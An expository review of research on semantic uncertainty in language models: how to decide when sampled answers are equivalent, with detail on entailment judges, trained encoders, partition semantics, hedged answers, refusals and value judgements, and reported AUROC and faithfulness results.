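Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that mutual entailment is the wrong relation to test. They divide every such method into an operator, which compares two responses, and an aggregator, which combines the comparisons into one score. Researchers have mostly worked on new aggregators and borrowed their operators from other tasks. Hoche and colleagues want an operator that tests whether two responses are factually equivalent, meaning that they give the same factual answer to the question, whatever else they contain.

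They trained one without asking anyone to label pairs as equivalent. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 3,160 questions ten times, and a larger model marked every answer right or wrong against a reference. The researchers kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. From each they drew triplets of two right answers and one wrong answer, and they trained an encoder, a model that turns the question and one answer into a list of numbers. The training loss for a triplet is

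max(0, s(right, wrong) − s(right, other right) + 0.2),

where s is the similarity of two lists. The loss reaches zero once the two right answers are more similar to each other than the first is to the wrong one, by at least 0.2. All three answers concern the same topic, so the encoder has to rely on the words that carry the answer. When the researchers took the wrong answers from different questions instead, average AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.705.

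They tested the encoder on six other models, using three datasets for each. Three of the models answer questions about images. To compute semantic entropy, they grouped answers whose similarity exceeded 0.5.

| Dataset | AUROC with an NLI judge | AUROC with the trained encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdVQA (images) | 0.637 | 0.666 |
| OK-VQA (images) | 0.643 | 0.733 |
| VizWiz (images) | 0.644 | 0.675 |
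| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 |
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 |
| Mean | 0.610 | 0.726 |

Across seven uncertainty scores and 18 combinations of model and dataset, the encoder improved 120 of 126 results. The best score with the encoder averaged 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best without it. Comparing answers also took about 0.04 seconds per question, down from over a second, because the encoder processes each answer once instead of once per pair.

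The improvement is too consistent to be luck, but the NLI judge did unusually badly. On WebQuestions it produced scores slightly worse than chance. Hoche and colleagues put no limit on answer length, whereas Farquhar and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, used GPT-3.5 as the judge and reported a mean AUROC of 0.790. The new results show that an NLI model is a poor judge of free-form answers, but not how the encoder compares with a capable general language model that is given the question.

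### Are two correct answers equivalent "by construction"?

To show how NLI models fail, Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 questions, sampled 20 answers to each, and paired the shortest correct answer with the longest. The NLI model's probability of entailment, averaged over both directions, was 0.291, while the trained encoder gave the same pairs an average similarity of 0.801. The researchers say that every pair is factually equivalent "by construction", and that the extra detail in the longer answer blocks entailment in one direction.

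Extra detail cannot be the whole explanation. If it were the only problem, the longer answer would still entail the shorter one, and the average over both directions would be about 0.5. In another test, they paired whole sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris" with bare reference answers such as "Paris", where the sentence adds only information already in the question. The NLI model's average on these pairs was even lower, at 0.265. The model seems to handle fragments poorly, and the shortest correct answer to a factual question is often a fragment.

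The phrase "by construction" also leaves out a choice about what counts as the same answer. In the paper's example, the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The shortest answer is "Charles Darwin", and the longest says that he wrote the book and published it in 1859. Both give the same answer to the question, but they make different claims, because someone could accept the first and reject the second. Suppose all ten samples name Darwin, but five date the book to 1859 and five to 1861. A judge of factual equivalence would put all ten in one group, for an uncertainty score of 0. That score is right for a user who only wants the author, but it would mislead a user who also relies on the date.

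The training method assumes that all correct answers to a question form a single group. This assumption fails for any question with several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", where "Africa" and "Asia" are both correct but different. It holds well enough for trivia questions with one answer, which make up most of the datasets in this field.

The encoder also has trouble with easier pairs. When the researchers changed only the key fact in a correct answer, for instance from Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace, it gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.45, just under the merging threshold of 0.5. Pairs of a full sentence and a bare reference answer averaged 0.574, just above it. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the answer-counting version's AUROC from 0.724 to 0.751. A stricter threshold separates more contradictory answers, but it must also split more answers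 that agree. So the grouping that detects errors best may not be the one that best matches people's idea of the same answer.

### Splitting long answers into claims

A judge can safely ignore the publication date if something else checks it. Farquhar and colleagues provide such a check for long texts by splitting them into single claims before grouping anything. Comparing resampled versions of a paragraph would not work, because one version may describe a person's family where the next describes their career. The model would appear uncertain about the facts when only their order had changed.

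The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The procedure then had five steps:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the biography, each as a separate sentence. The 21 biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
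4. The judge groups the three new answers together with the original claim, and the entropy of the groups is the score for that question.
5. The average over the six questions is the score for the claim.

If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided", the researchers set the score to its maximum. They agreed with the list of claims for every biography, but found that the questions did not always target the claim well, which they name as the main source of error. The procedure also requires many new answers, eighteen per claim and about 130 for a typical biography.

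A sentence about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and when it appeared would become two claims, each with its own questions. If the model is uncertain about the date, its answers to the date questions will vary, so the judge can be lenient when it compares answers about the author.

### One-way entailment without contradiction

For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the test. They counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, which they call a "non-defeating" form of mutual entailment. They had found that a DeBERTa NLI model worked best on this task, but it missed somewhat more true entailments than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The looser rule can still group two answers correctly when the model misses the entailment in one direction. It also suits the procedure, because a full claim often contains more information than a one-word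 answer. If three short answers agree with the claim but do not entail all of it, strict mutual entailment puts the claim in its own group and gives a score of 0.56, while the looser rule groups all four together and gives 0.

The looser rule merges the year with the full date in the BSkyB answers, which removes the false alarm. It would also merge "brain" with "central nervous system", repeating the encephalitis error. A vague answer can join almost any group, since "a scientist" fits both "a chemist" and "a geologist". Because the relation is not transitive, the groups can then depend on the order of the answers. The rule can also hide an invented detail. If nine answers give 1998 and one gives 3 March 1998, it returns an uncertainty of 0, even though none of the other nine supports the exact date.

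*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose between a strict and a loose setting for merging answers. The strict setting averages the probabilities of entailment in the two directions and keeps answers apart if either direction looks like a contradiction. The loose setting takes the higher probability and does not check for contradiction. Both merge answers that score at least 0.8. If a long answer entails a short one with probability 0.95 and the short one entails the long one with probability 0.30, the strict score is 0.625 and the answers stay apart, while the loose score is 0.95 and they merge. With Llama3-8B on TriviaQA, the full grouping method raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.828 to 0.870. However, that method also uses exact matching, embeddings and a step that revises doubtful groups,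 and the paper does not report results for the two settings separately.

### Keeping the direction of entailment

Another approach is to record the direction of entailment instead of labeling each pair of answers the same or different. Liang and colleagues note that sorting answers into separate groups makes the strongest assumption about how they are related. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) keeps the two entailment probabilities for each pair as separate arrows in a graph. Averaging them would lose information, because an average of 0.5 could mean that one answer clearly entails the other but not the reverse, or that the judge is unsure about both directions.

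Dong and colleagues compute an entropy from such arrows. They first group answers by mutual entailment, then draw an arrow from each group to every more general group it entails. A group that no other group entails is called a root. They give each root its own probability plus that of every group it entails, and rescale the totals to sum to one. They then multiply the entropy of the roots by 1 + I, where I measures how much the roots contradict one another, from 0 for no contradiction to 1 if every pair conflicts.

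For the three BSkyB answers, the only root is 1 October 1998. It receives all the probability, so the score is correctly 0. With Falcon-7B-instruct, the method beat ordinary semantic entropy on all four datasets. Its AUROC was 0.849 against 0.824 on TriviaQA and 0.752 against 0.681 on the Google questions, with a margin of error of about 0.04 to 0.05 on each figure. Across models and datasets, the improvement tended to be larger where one-way entailment was more common (a correlation of 0.57). Part of the improvement comes from the multiplier for contradictions rather than from one-way entailment.

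Moving probability towards the most specific answer can give all of it to an invented detail. In the example with nine answers of 1998 and one of 3 March 1998, the invented day becomes the only root, so the score is 0, as it is under the looser rule. The score also doesn't reflect agreement at a more general level. If three answers name different days in 1958, there are three conflicting roots, and the score is 2 × ln 3, or 2.20. A fourth answer that gives only the year adds equally to all three roots, so the score stays at 2.20, although all four answers agree on the year.

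### Grouping by how answers resolve the question

The BSkyB and encephalitis examples need opposite treatment because of what the person asking wants to know. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof developed a theory of questions in the 1980s that makes this precise. As *Question answering* explains, they treat a question as a partition, a division of all possible situations into cells that do not overlap. Two situations belong to the same cell if the question has the same complete answer in both. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022) illustrates the theory with a world that contains only John and Mary. "Who walks?" then has four cells: only John walks, only Mary walks, both walk, or neither does.

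This suggests a test for whether two answers are the same. Write Q for the question and Q(A) for the set of cells that answer A leaves open, meaning the cells with at least one situation in which A is true. Then A and B are the same answer to Q if

Q(A) = Q(B).

Equality is an equivalence relation, so this test always sorts answers into groups that don't overlap. The looser rule for biographies can't guarantee that. The test also ignores additions that have no bearing on the question. For example, "Charles Darwin" and the longer sentence with the publication date count as the same answer to "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" because they leave open the same cell of the question.

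If the BSkyB question is about the year, "1998" and "1 October 1998" both leave the same one cell open, and the entropy is 0. If it is about the day, "1998" leaves 365 cells open while the full date leaves one, and the entropy is 0.64. In the encephalitis example, a medical student needs to know the organ, so "brain" and "central nervous system" are different answers. They would be the same answer if the question asked which body system the disease affects.

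In the theory, one question entails another if it partitions the possibilities more finely. "Which day?" entails "Which year?", for example, so answers that leave open the same days must also leave open the same years. Moving to a finer question therefore has the same effect as using a stricter judge, because it can split groups of answers but never merge them. Somebody must decide how finely to divide the possibilities before a set of answers can have an uncertainty score.

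The wording of a question often doesn't settle whether a partial or more detailed answer is a different answer. "When" might ask for a year or a day. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* gives the example of a picture of a blue children's T-shirt with the question "What kind of shirt is this?". People might answer "blue", "child's" or "small", each of which belongs to a different set of alternatives. All three answers can be true at once, so their variety reflects an unclear question rather than uncertainty about the shirt. *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically* points out that shared knowledge also matters. If both parties already know that the BSkyB launch fell on 1 October of some year, "1998" tells the questioner the exact day.

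Philosophers have extended these ideas from questions to topics in general. In papers from 1988, David Lewis also treated a subject matter as a partition. Two possible worlds belong to the same cell of the subject matter "the seventeenth century" if their seventeenth centuries are exactly alike. Stephen Yablo's book *Aboutness* (2014) allows cells to overlap, and counts one claim as part of another only if it follows from the other and brings in no new subject. "Darwin wrote it" is part of "Darwin wrote it and published it in 1859". "Darwin or Wallace wrote it" follows from "Darwin wrote it" but is not part of it, because it brings in Wallace. The looser rule for biographies would merge "Darwin" with "Darwin or Wallace", because the first entails the second and they don't contradict each other, and the doubt about Wallace would be lost. The partition test separates them because the first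 allows only one author and the second allows two.

Partitioning possible situations does not fix every problem with entailment. The wrong answers to 17 × 24 are false in every possible situation, so they rule out every cell of the partition and would all still count as the same answer. A practical judge has to use a list of candidate answers, here the whole numbers, instead of a partition of possible situations.

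### What people accept in place of a reference answer

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected over 23,000 human ratings of a similar relation. Raters saw a question, the passage that contained the answer, a reference answer and a model's answer. They judged whether the model's answer gave at least as much information as the reference, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. Raters accepted 55% of the answers that did not match the reference exactly.

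Raters' judgments often depended on the question. For a question about which types of teachers were retiring, "secondary school" was as good as "secondary school teachers". For one about the weather in Southern California, "rain" was not an acceptable substitute for "infrequent rain". Two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84, which shows that people can consistently judge ordinary factual answers relative to the question. Alpha was only 0.35 for the contested inference pairs in VariErr, but those pairs were much harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the question.

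The relation is deliberately asymmetric. A model's answer gets full credit if it adds relevant detail to the reference answer, but not if it omits relevant detail. This makes sense for marking, where the reference sets the standard. Sampled answers have no reference, so if a procedure sorted them using this relation unchanged, the groups would depend on which answer happened to come first. For example, "1 October 1998" could join a group that began with "1998", but "1998" could not join one that began with the full date.

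### Choosing the level of detail

A system can look for the level of detail at which its answers agree, instead of fixing one level. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) reports that ChatGPT, when asked for the economist Mark Bils's date of birth, answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three days are wrong, but the year is right. Semantic entropy is 1.10 if the judge groups these answers by day and 0 if it groups them by year. A system that used only the score for days would refuse to answer, although it could have correctly said "1958".

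Yona and colleagues built a set of 12,452 questions whose correct answers range from specific to general, such as Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England for a birthplace. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level, and a separate informativeness score falls as the answer becomes more general. Their method samples several answers and uses a language model to state what the answers have in common. With Google's PaLM 2-M, it cut wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure reduced errors by a similar amount, but the model did not answer about 20% of the questions, compared with 7% under the new method.

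The researchers acknowledge that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model might say "Russia" because a person's name sounds Russian. Low entropy over countries is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than low entropy over towns. At a coarse enough level, such as the planet where an actress was born, every model looks certain, but the answer is uninformative.

Measures of calibration depend on the same choice. A model is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration relative to a function B that assigns each answer to a group. Confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model is right if the reference answer falls into that group. In the Bils example, if B groups answers by day, the model has a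 confidence of one third and is wrong, but if B groups them by year, it has a confidence of 1 and is right.

They prove that a model is calibrated for a given B exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence in those groups would improve its predictions of text. Ordinary training should already make such easy improvements if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to fall into each group. In more than 650 experiments, models with only this training were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Many became poorly calibrated after training as chat assistants, or when they reasoned step by step about mathematics.

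However, a model can be well calibrated even if B groups answers badly. If B put every possible answer in one group, the model would always have a confidence of 1 and always be right, so it would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

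## Is a hedged answer a different answer?

"Paris" and "probably Paris" are equally specific, since both name one city, but the second expresses less confidence. Some models hedge like this unprompted and others do when asked, so anyone who groups answers by meaning needs a rule for hedges.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" ten times, with four answers of "Paris", three of "probably Paris" and three of "I'm not sure, but I think Paris". Grouping by city puts all ten together and gives a semantic entropy of 0. Grouping by the wording of confidence gives three groups, with proportions 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and an entropy of 1.09, the same as for four answers of Paris, three of Rome and three of London. The higher score is misleading because all ten answers name the same city. But the score of 0 doesn't reflect the hedging in six of the answers, since ten unhedged answers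 of "Paris" would also score 0.

### What "probably" does to a sentence

Philosophers and linguists call words like "might" and "probably" epistemic modals, because they concern what someone knows or has reason to believe. On the standard account, which the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed from the late 1970s, these words are part of what a sentence claims. "It might be Paris" is true if Paris is the capital in some possible situation that fits the relevant information. "It's probably Paris" is true if, given that information, the situations in which Paris is the capital are more likely than the others. Both sentences are therefore about the information as well as the city. Neither "Paris" nor "probably Paris" entails the other, because Paris could be the capital even if all the available evidence pointed to Lyon, and the evidence could point to Paris even if the capital were Lyon.

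The philosopher Seth Yalcin challenged this kind of account in *Epistemic Modals* (2007). It is odd to assert "It's raining and I don't know that it's raining", but easy to suppose that both parts are true. Yet "Suppose it's raining and it might not be raining" makes no sense. If "it might not be raining" simply described what the speaker knows, the two suppositions should be equally easy. Yalcin concludes that people who use words like "might" and "probably" express a state of mind without describing it. Someone who says "probably Paris" expresses more confidence that the answer is Paris than that it isn't, much as someone who says "ouch" expresses pain without reporting it. A defender of Kratzer can reply that, inside a supposition, "might" depends on the supposed information instead of what the speaker knows.

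Yalcin also changes the definition of entailment, so that premises entail a conclusion if every state of mind that accepts the premises also accepts the conclusion. Anyone who fully accepts "Paris" is more than half confident in it, so "Paris" entails "probably Paris", but "probably Paris" still doesn't entail "Paris".

On both theories, then, entailment between the plain and hedged answers does not run in both directions. A judge that applied the strict test perfectly would split the sample and produce the misleading score. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which accepts entailment in one direction if there is no contradiction. That rule would merge the two answers on Yalcin's view but not on Kratzer's.

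The test based on Groenendijk and Stokhof's theory, which compares the answers each reply leaves open, does no better. Taken literally, "probably Paris" rules out no city, because the probable answer can turn out to be wrong. "Probably Rome" and "I don't know" rule out no city either, so the test would put all three in one group. "I think Paris" also rules out no city, because it is literally about the speaker's opinion. In conversation, people treat the hedged replies as tentative answers that name a city. To group them by city, a judge has to set the hedges aside before comparing them.

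### When nothing remains

A refusal contains no answer to compare. Ten replies such as "I don't know", "That information isn't available" and "I can't say" score 0 if the judge groups them together, the same as complete certainty. If the judge puts each reply in its own group because the wording differs, they score 2.30, the same as ten conflicting answers.

Lamb and colleagues audited an NLI judge that was right 94% of the time, and its main weakness was false splits of this kind. The judge put verbose refusals and replies of the form "I am not sure, but..." in separate groups, although they conveyed the same lack of information. These splits are clearly mistakes about meaning, but they may help a detector, because correct grouping would lower the score to 0 and make the model look certain about questions it couldn't answer. If a reply that begins "I am not sure, but" goes on to name something,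 it belongs with the other answers that name the same thing.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. When Llama 3.1 refused to answer a TriviaQA question on every run, semantic entropy was low. They call this an artifact of using semantic entropy as a proxy for uncertainty, not a fault in the model, which "knows that it does not know".

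Farquhar and colleagues' refusal rule for the biographies sets the score to its maximum when more than half of the answers contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". With three new answers and the original claim, that maximum is ln 4, or 1.39. They needed the rule only for the biographies, because the models in their other experiments seldom refused. It makes sense there because the biography has already made the claim, so a model that can't answer a question about it probably had little basis for it.

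But matching phrases is a crude way to find refusals. It would miss three answers of "I don't know", which contain none of the four phrases. A judge would probably group those answers together, separately from the original claim, for a score of 0.56. A correct answer that mentions the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier, on the other hand, could count as a refusal. The researchers asked for very short answers partly because GPT-4 otherwise gave "long, convoluted and highly hedged answers". Short answers are easier to group, but asking for them removes the model's expressions of doubt before anyone can measure them.

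Matta and colleagues instead remove refusals, then calculate an answer's confidence as its group's share of the remaining samples. If a model refuses 15 times out of 16 and answers "Rome" once, "Rome" gets a confidence of 1.

The choice of rule can decide the result, as two imaginary samples show:

| Treatment of refusals | Ten refusals | Six refusals, four answers of "Paris" |
| --- | --- | --- |
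| Put them in one group | 0 | 0.67 |
| Split them by phrasing | 2.30 | 1.75 |
| Use the maximum if more than half refuse | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Leave them out | No score | 0 |

The best row depends on the purpose. Someone looking for false statements has no reason to flag ten refusals, which contain none. Someone deciding which questions to pass to a human expert would want them at the top of the list. Refusals also have different causes. A model may respond "I can't give medical advice" whether or not it knows the answer, but a sincere "I don't know" is evidence that it doesn't.

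### Scoring the claim and the hedge separately

Another approach is to measure how firmly a model states a claim, measure how consistently it makes that claim, and check whether the two match. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define two quantities for each claim:

- Decisiveness, d, is the probability that a reader would give the claim, going only by the wording of the response.
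- Confidence, c, is 1 minus the share of other sampled answers that contradict the claim. They draw 20 of these.

The faithfulness of a response with one claim is then

1 − |d − c|,

and a response with several claims gets the average. A language model extracts the claim from its hedges, estimates d and looks for contradictions. "Probably 1955" contradicts "1961" just as much as "1955" does, so hedges have no effect on c. The researchers chose contradiction over mutual entailment because they did not want an answer of "Hawaii" to count against "Honolulu, Hawaii".

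In the Paris sample, no answer contradicts another, so c is 1 for every answer. The plain answers have a faithfulness of 1. If readers would give "probably Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "I'm not sure, but I think Paris" 0.5, those answers have faithfulness scores of 0.7 and 0.5, because the model is hedging more than its consistency warrants. A model that firmly named a different city every time would be hedging too little, and its faithfulness would be near 0.

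This calculation treats consistency as the model's real degree of belief. Matta and colleagues state that assumption explicitly and note that work based on repeated sampling usually leaves it unstated. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it on every run. If it adds "probably", the hedge helps the reader but lowers the faithfulness score. Yona and colleagues accept this consequence. They want the wording to reflect the model's state, and argue that hedging a fully confident claim would misrepresent that state, even if the claim is false.

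### How well do hedges match consistency?

To compare models, Yona and colleagues sort responses into ten bands of confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the ten results. A model that is always firm has d = 1, so the faithfulness of each response equals its confidence c, which averages 0.5 across the bands.

They tested five models from the GPT and Gemini families on questions about films, books and people (PopQA) and on real Google queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when unsure helped a little, but many scores hardly changed, and the highest was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. The models hedged some claims that they made consistently, and stated others firmly even though their answers conflicted. The instruction could also change the claim. When asked who wrote the screenplay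 for *The Dress*, one model firmly named Harold Pinter under the ordinary prompt but answered "probably Alex van Warmerdam" under a hedging prompt. The scores leave out refusals, which rose from 1% of responses to as much as 10% under the hedging prompts.

A model can score well on this scale by hedging every answer in the same way. Yona and colleagues present 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence, which is right for a model that is always firm. If a model instead attached "it's possible that" to every answer, and readers took this to mean a probability of 0.5, the distance between d and c would average 0.25, for a score of 0.75. That would beat every prompt in the study, though the hedge would convey nothing about individual answers. *MetaFaith* (2025) guards against this by also calculating the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which a uniform hedge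 cannot raise.

Newer models have improved only modestly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models, which is still below the score that uniform hedging would produce.

The same hedge from the same model stands for different levels of confidence in different tasks. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether each model uses hedges consistently, even if in its own way, such as regularly using "perhaps" when its confidence is high. They calculated a model's average confidence behind each hedge on one dataset, then used that average to predict its confidence in other sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 for new questions from the same dataset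 and 0.26 for questions from different datasets.

The models also made little distinction between different hedges. Most ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Gemini-3.1-Pro was among the steadiest models across tasks, with an error of 0.12, but its average confidence barely changed with the hedge it used. For these models, grouping answers by hedge would mostly record differences in phrasing.

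### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Training works better than prompting. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of several thousand questions and calculated the confidence of each answer from the others. They then had another model rewrite the answers with matching hedges, and trained the original model on the results. The hedges came from research on how people interpret such words. For example, "possible" covered confidence from 0.40 to 0.55, and "very likely" from 0.80 to 0.90.

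For OLMo2 13B, an open model, training raised faithfulness on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78. Uniform hedging scores just below that, but the trained model used the whole range of hedges. Assigning those hedges at random in the same proportions would have scored about 0.63, so the model's wording tracks its consistency. The training carried over to two other sets of questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. To check that the model still gave the same answers, the researchers grouped samples from before and after training by content, ignoring hedges, and found little change in the distribution.

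Below a confidence of about 0.4, however, the hedges become denials. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did, and on another run that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell did. These are defensible statements of probability but very strange answers, because a person with a weak hunch would say "My best guess is Elsley, but I'm far from sure". About a third of the model's PopQA answers fell into the lowest category, "impossible".

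A judge that ignores hedges would group "It is impossible that Elsley directed it" with "Elsley directed it", though most readers would take the two as contradictory. Marking answers can run into the same problem. Eikema and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it, so an answer that said the correct director could not have directed the film would have counted as right. They report that accuracy on PopQA fell only from 23.6% to 21.9%, but these figures do not measure how often a reader would have taken the correct name to be the answer.

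### What is lost when hedges are stripped

Some qualifications are part of an answer's content and don't express confidence. Yona and colleagues give the example of a question about when a Harry Potter film came out, with the answer "If you mean the global premiere date, the answer is 4 November 2001". The opening clause specifies which question the date answers. Similarly, "As of my last update" limits a claim to a certain time. If a judge discards such phrases along with "probably", it can treat answers to different questions as the same.

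True hedges carry information too, and Ji and colleagues measured how much it helps in detecting hallucinations. They had a language model rate the doubt expressed in each sampled answer and averaged the ratings for each question. For Llama 3.1, the correlation between this average and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, so the two can be almost unrelated. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on both measures. Averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the AUROC for detecting hallucinations was as follows:

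| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Expressed doubt | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.743 | 0.710 | 0.758 |
| NQ-Open (Google queries) | 0.622 | 0.604 | 0.658 |
| PopQA | 0.635 | 0.697 | 0.750 |

Adding expressed doubt improved on semantic entropy in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The gain was largest on PopQA, perhaps because models refused more questions there. Llama refused 43% of PopQA questions but only 5% of TriviaQA questions. However, the classifier needs answers already labeled as hallucinated or not.

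When a model gives conflicting answers and states each one firmly, its semantic entropy is high but it expresses little doubt. Ji and colleagues found that many hallucinations fit this pattern. A score that ignores hedges can't distinguish these answers from equally varied ones that the model presents as guesses, although only the firm answers are likely to mislead a reader.

This difference also affects how researchers evaluate detectors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that only a confident error should count as a hallucination, and they classify refusals and tentative wrong answers separately as expressed uncertainty. They used two models to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors. Part of a method's AUROC can therefore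 come from questions on which the model already expressed doubt. In a survey of 24 researchers who had written hallucination papers, 23 agreed that the field should distinguish the two, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

Kim and colleagues classify questions rather than individual responses. They put each question to the model in many forms, some of which include the instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. If the model never answers correctly and expresses doubt at least once, they classify the question as expressed uncertainty. This class may therefore include questions that the model originally answered falsely and with no sign of doubt.

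## When do two value judgements say the same thing?

Hedges affect how firmly a model makes a claim. With moral, political and advisory questions, people can also disagree about what the claim is. Suppose a user asks, "Should I report a colleague who pads her expenses?", and a model answers ten times. Five answers recommend reporting her, three recommend speaking to her first and then reporting her, and two say it depends. Sorting the answers into these three groups gives a semantic entropy of 1.03. If the judge merges the first two groups because both end in a report, the entropy falls to 0.50.

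Both groupings are linguistically acceptable. The first suits a user who wants to know what to do next, and the second suits one who wants to know whether the company should be told at all. The right grouping of the BSkyB dates also depended on the user, but she only had to decide how much detail she needed. Here the choice is partly moral. Someone who thinks a colleague deserves a chance to explain will regard the conversation as the main point of the advice, while someone who cares only about the company's money will regard it as a procedural detail. A judge that merges the two kinds of answer is therefore applying the second person's view.

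The answers may also give reasons. Suppose three of the five that recommend reporting appeal to honesty, and the other two appeal to fairness towards colleagues who claim correctly. The same ten answers can then have at least four scores:

| What the judge compares | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict and reason | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 1.37 |
| What to do first | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 |
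| Whether to report | 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| Whether to report, leaving out "it depends" | 8 | 0 |

### Facts, evaluations and loaded words

Strict mutual entailment tends to give the highest of these scores. "Report her, because she lied" and "Report her, because it's unfair to the others" give the same advice, but neither entails the other, so a strict judge counts them as different answers.

People can also agree on all the facts and evaluate them differently. Two answers might both state that the colleague claimed £40 for a dinner she never ate, but one might call this theft and the other a perk of a badly paid job. David Hume complained that writers pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining how the second follows from the first, and many philosophers have concluded that facts alone never entail an evaluation. Language technology uses a looser standard, under which one sentence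 entails another if most readers would infer it. By that standard, "She lied to get the money" probably entails "She did something wrong". The groups produced by a judge trained on readers' labels therefore reflect common moral assumptions.

Loaded words such as "padded", "rounded up" and "stole" can all describe the same expense claim. Frege held that "dog" and "cur" make the same contribution to the thought a sentence expresses, although "cur" adds contempt. On his view, a judge should merge two answers that differ only in this way. That is right for a user who wants the facts, but it would hide the differences in wording that a researcher needs to measure political slant.

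"Cruel" is a harder case than "cur". In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick" because they describe and evaluate at the same time, whereas "wrong" describes very little. R. M. Hare thought one could separate the two parts, so that "cruel" would mean something like "deliberately causing suffering", plus condemnation. John McDowell doubted that anyone could pick out cruel acts without understanding why people condemn them. If Hare is right, a judge can compare the descriptions first and then the attitudes, much as Yona and colleagues separate a claim from its hedge, but there may be no neutral description to compare if McDowell is right.

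### What two people share when both say "it is wrong"

Suppose two people say that padding expenses is wrong. One thinks so because it harms the company, and the other because it breaks a promise. Philosophers disagree about whether they have said the same thing.

Expressivists hold that evaluative sentences express attitudes instead of reporting facts. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer compared "Stealing money is wrong" to writing "Stealing money!!", where the exclamation marks convey disapproval. On this view, two speakers belong in one group if they express the same attitude to the same act. But Ayer also held that such sentences are neither true nor false. The usual definition of entailment depends on truth, so it does not apply to them, and a judge would have to compare the attitudes instead.

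Peter Geach raised a problem for the view that calling something wrong expresses disapproval. Someone who says "If padding expenses is wrong, then helping a friend to do it is wrong" need not disapprove of anything, yet the sentence can still be a premise in a valid argument. This matters for advice because "it depends" answers contain many such conditionals. Later expressivists have tried to explain entailment through the states of mind that sentences express, as Yalcin does for "probably".

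Another view is that "wrong" means something like "forbidden by my standards". The two speakers then say different things, just as two people who both say "I'm hungry" do, because each is talking about themselves. A judge who accepted this view would put answers that look identical into separate groups. Someone who says "It's wrong" would also not contradict someone with other standards who says "It isn't", which is hard to accept.

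Max Kölbel's relativism avoids that result. In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), he considers cases where one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He argues that the same claim can be true from one perspective and not from another, and that a mistake means believing what is not true from one's own perspective. This is his reply to the objection that one of the two must believe something false. On this view, two speakers who give the same verdict make the same claim, so a judge should group them together. Opposite verdicts still belong in different groups, but the entropy they produce is no longer a sign that some of the answers are mistaken.

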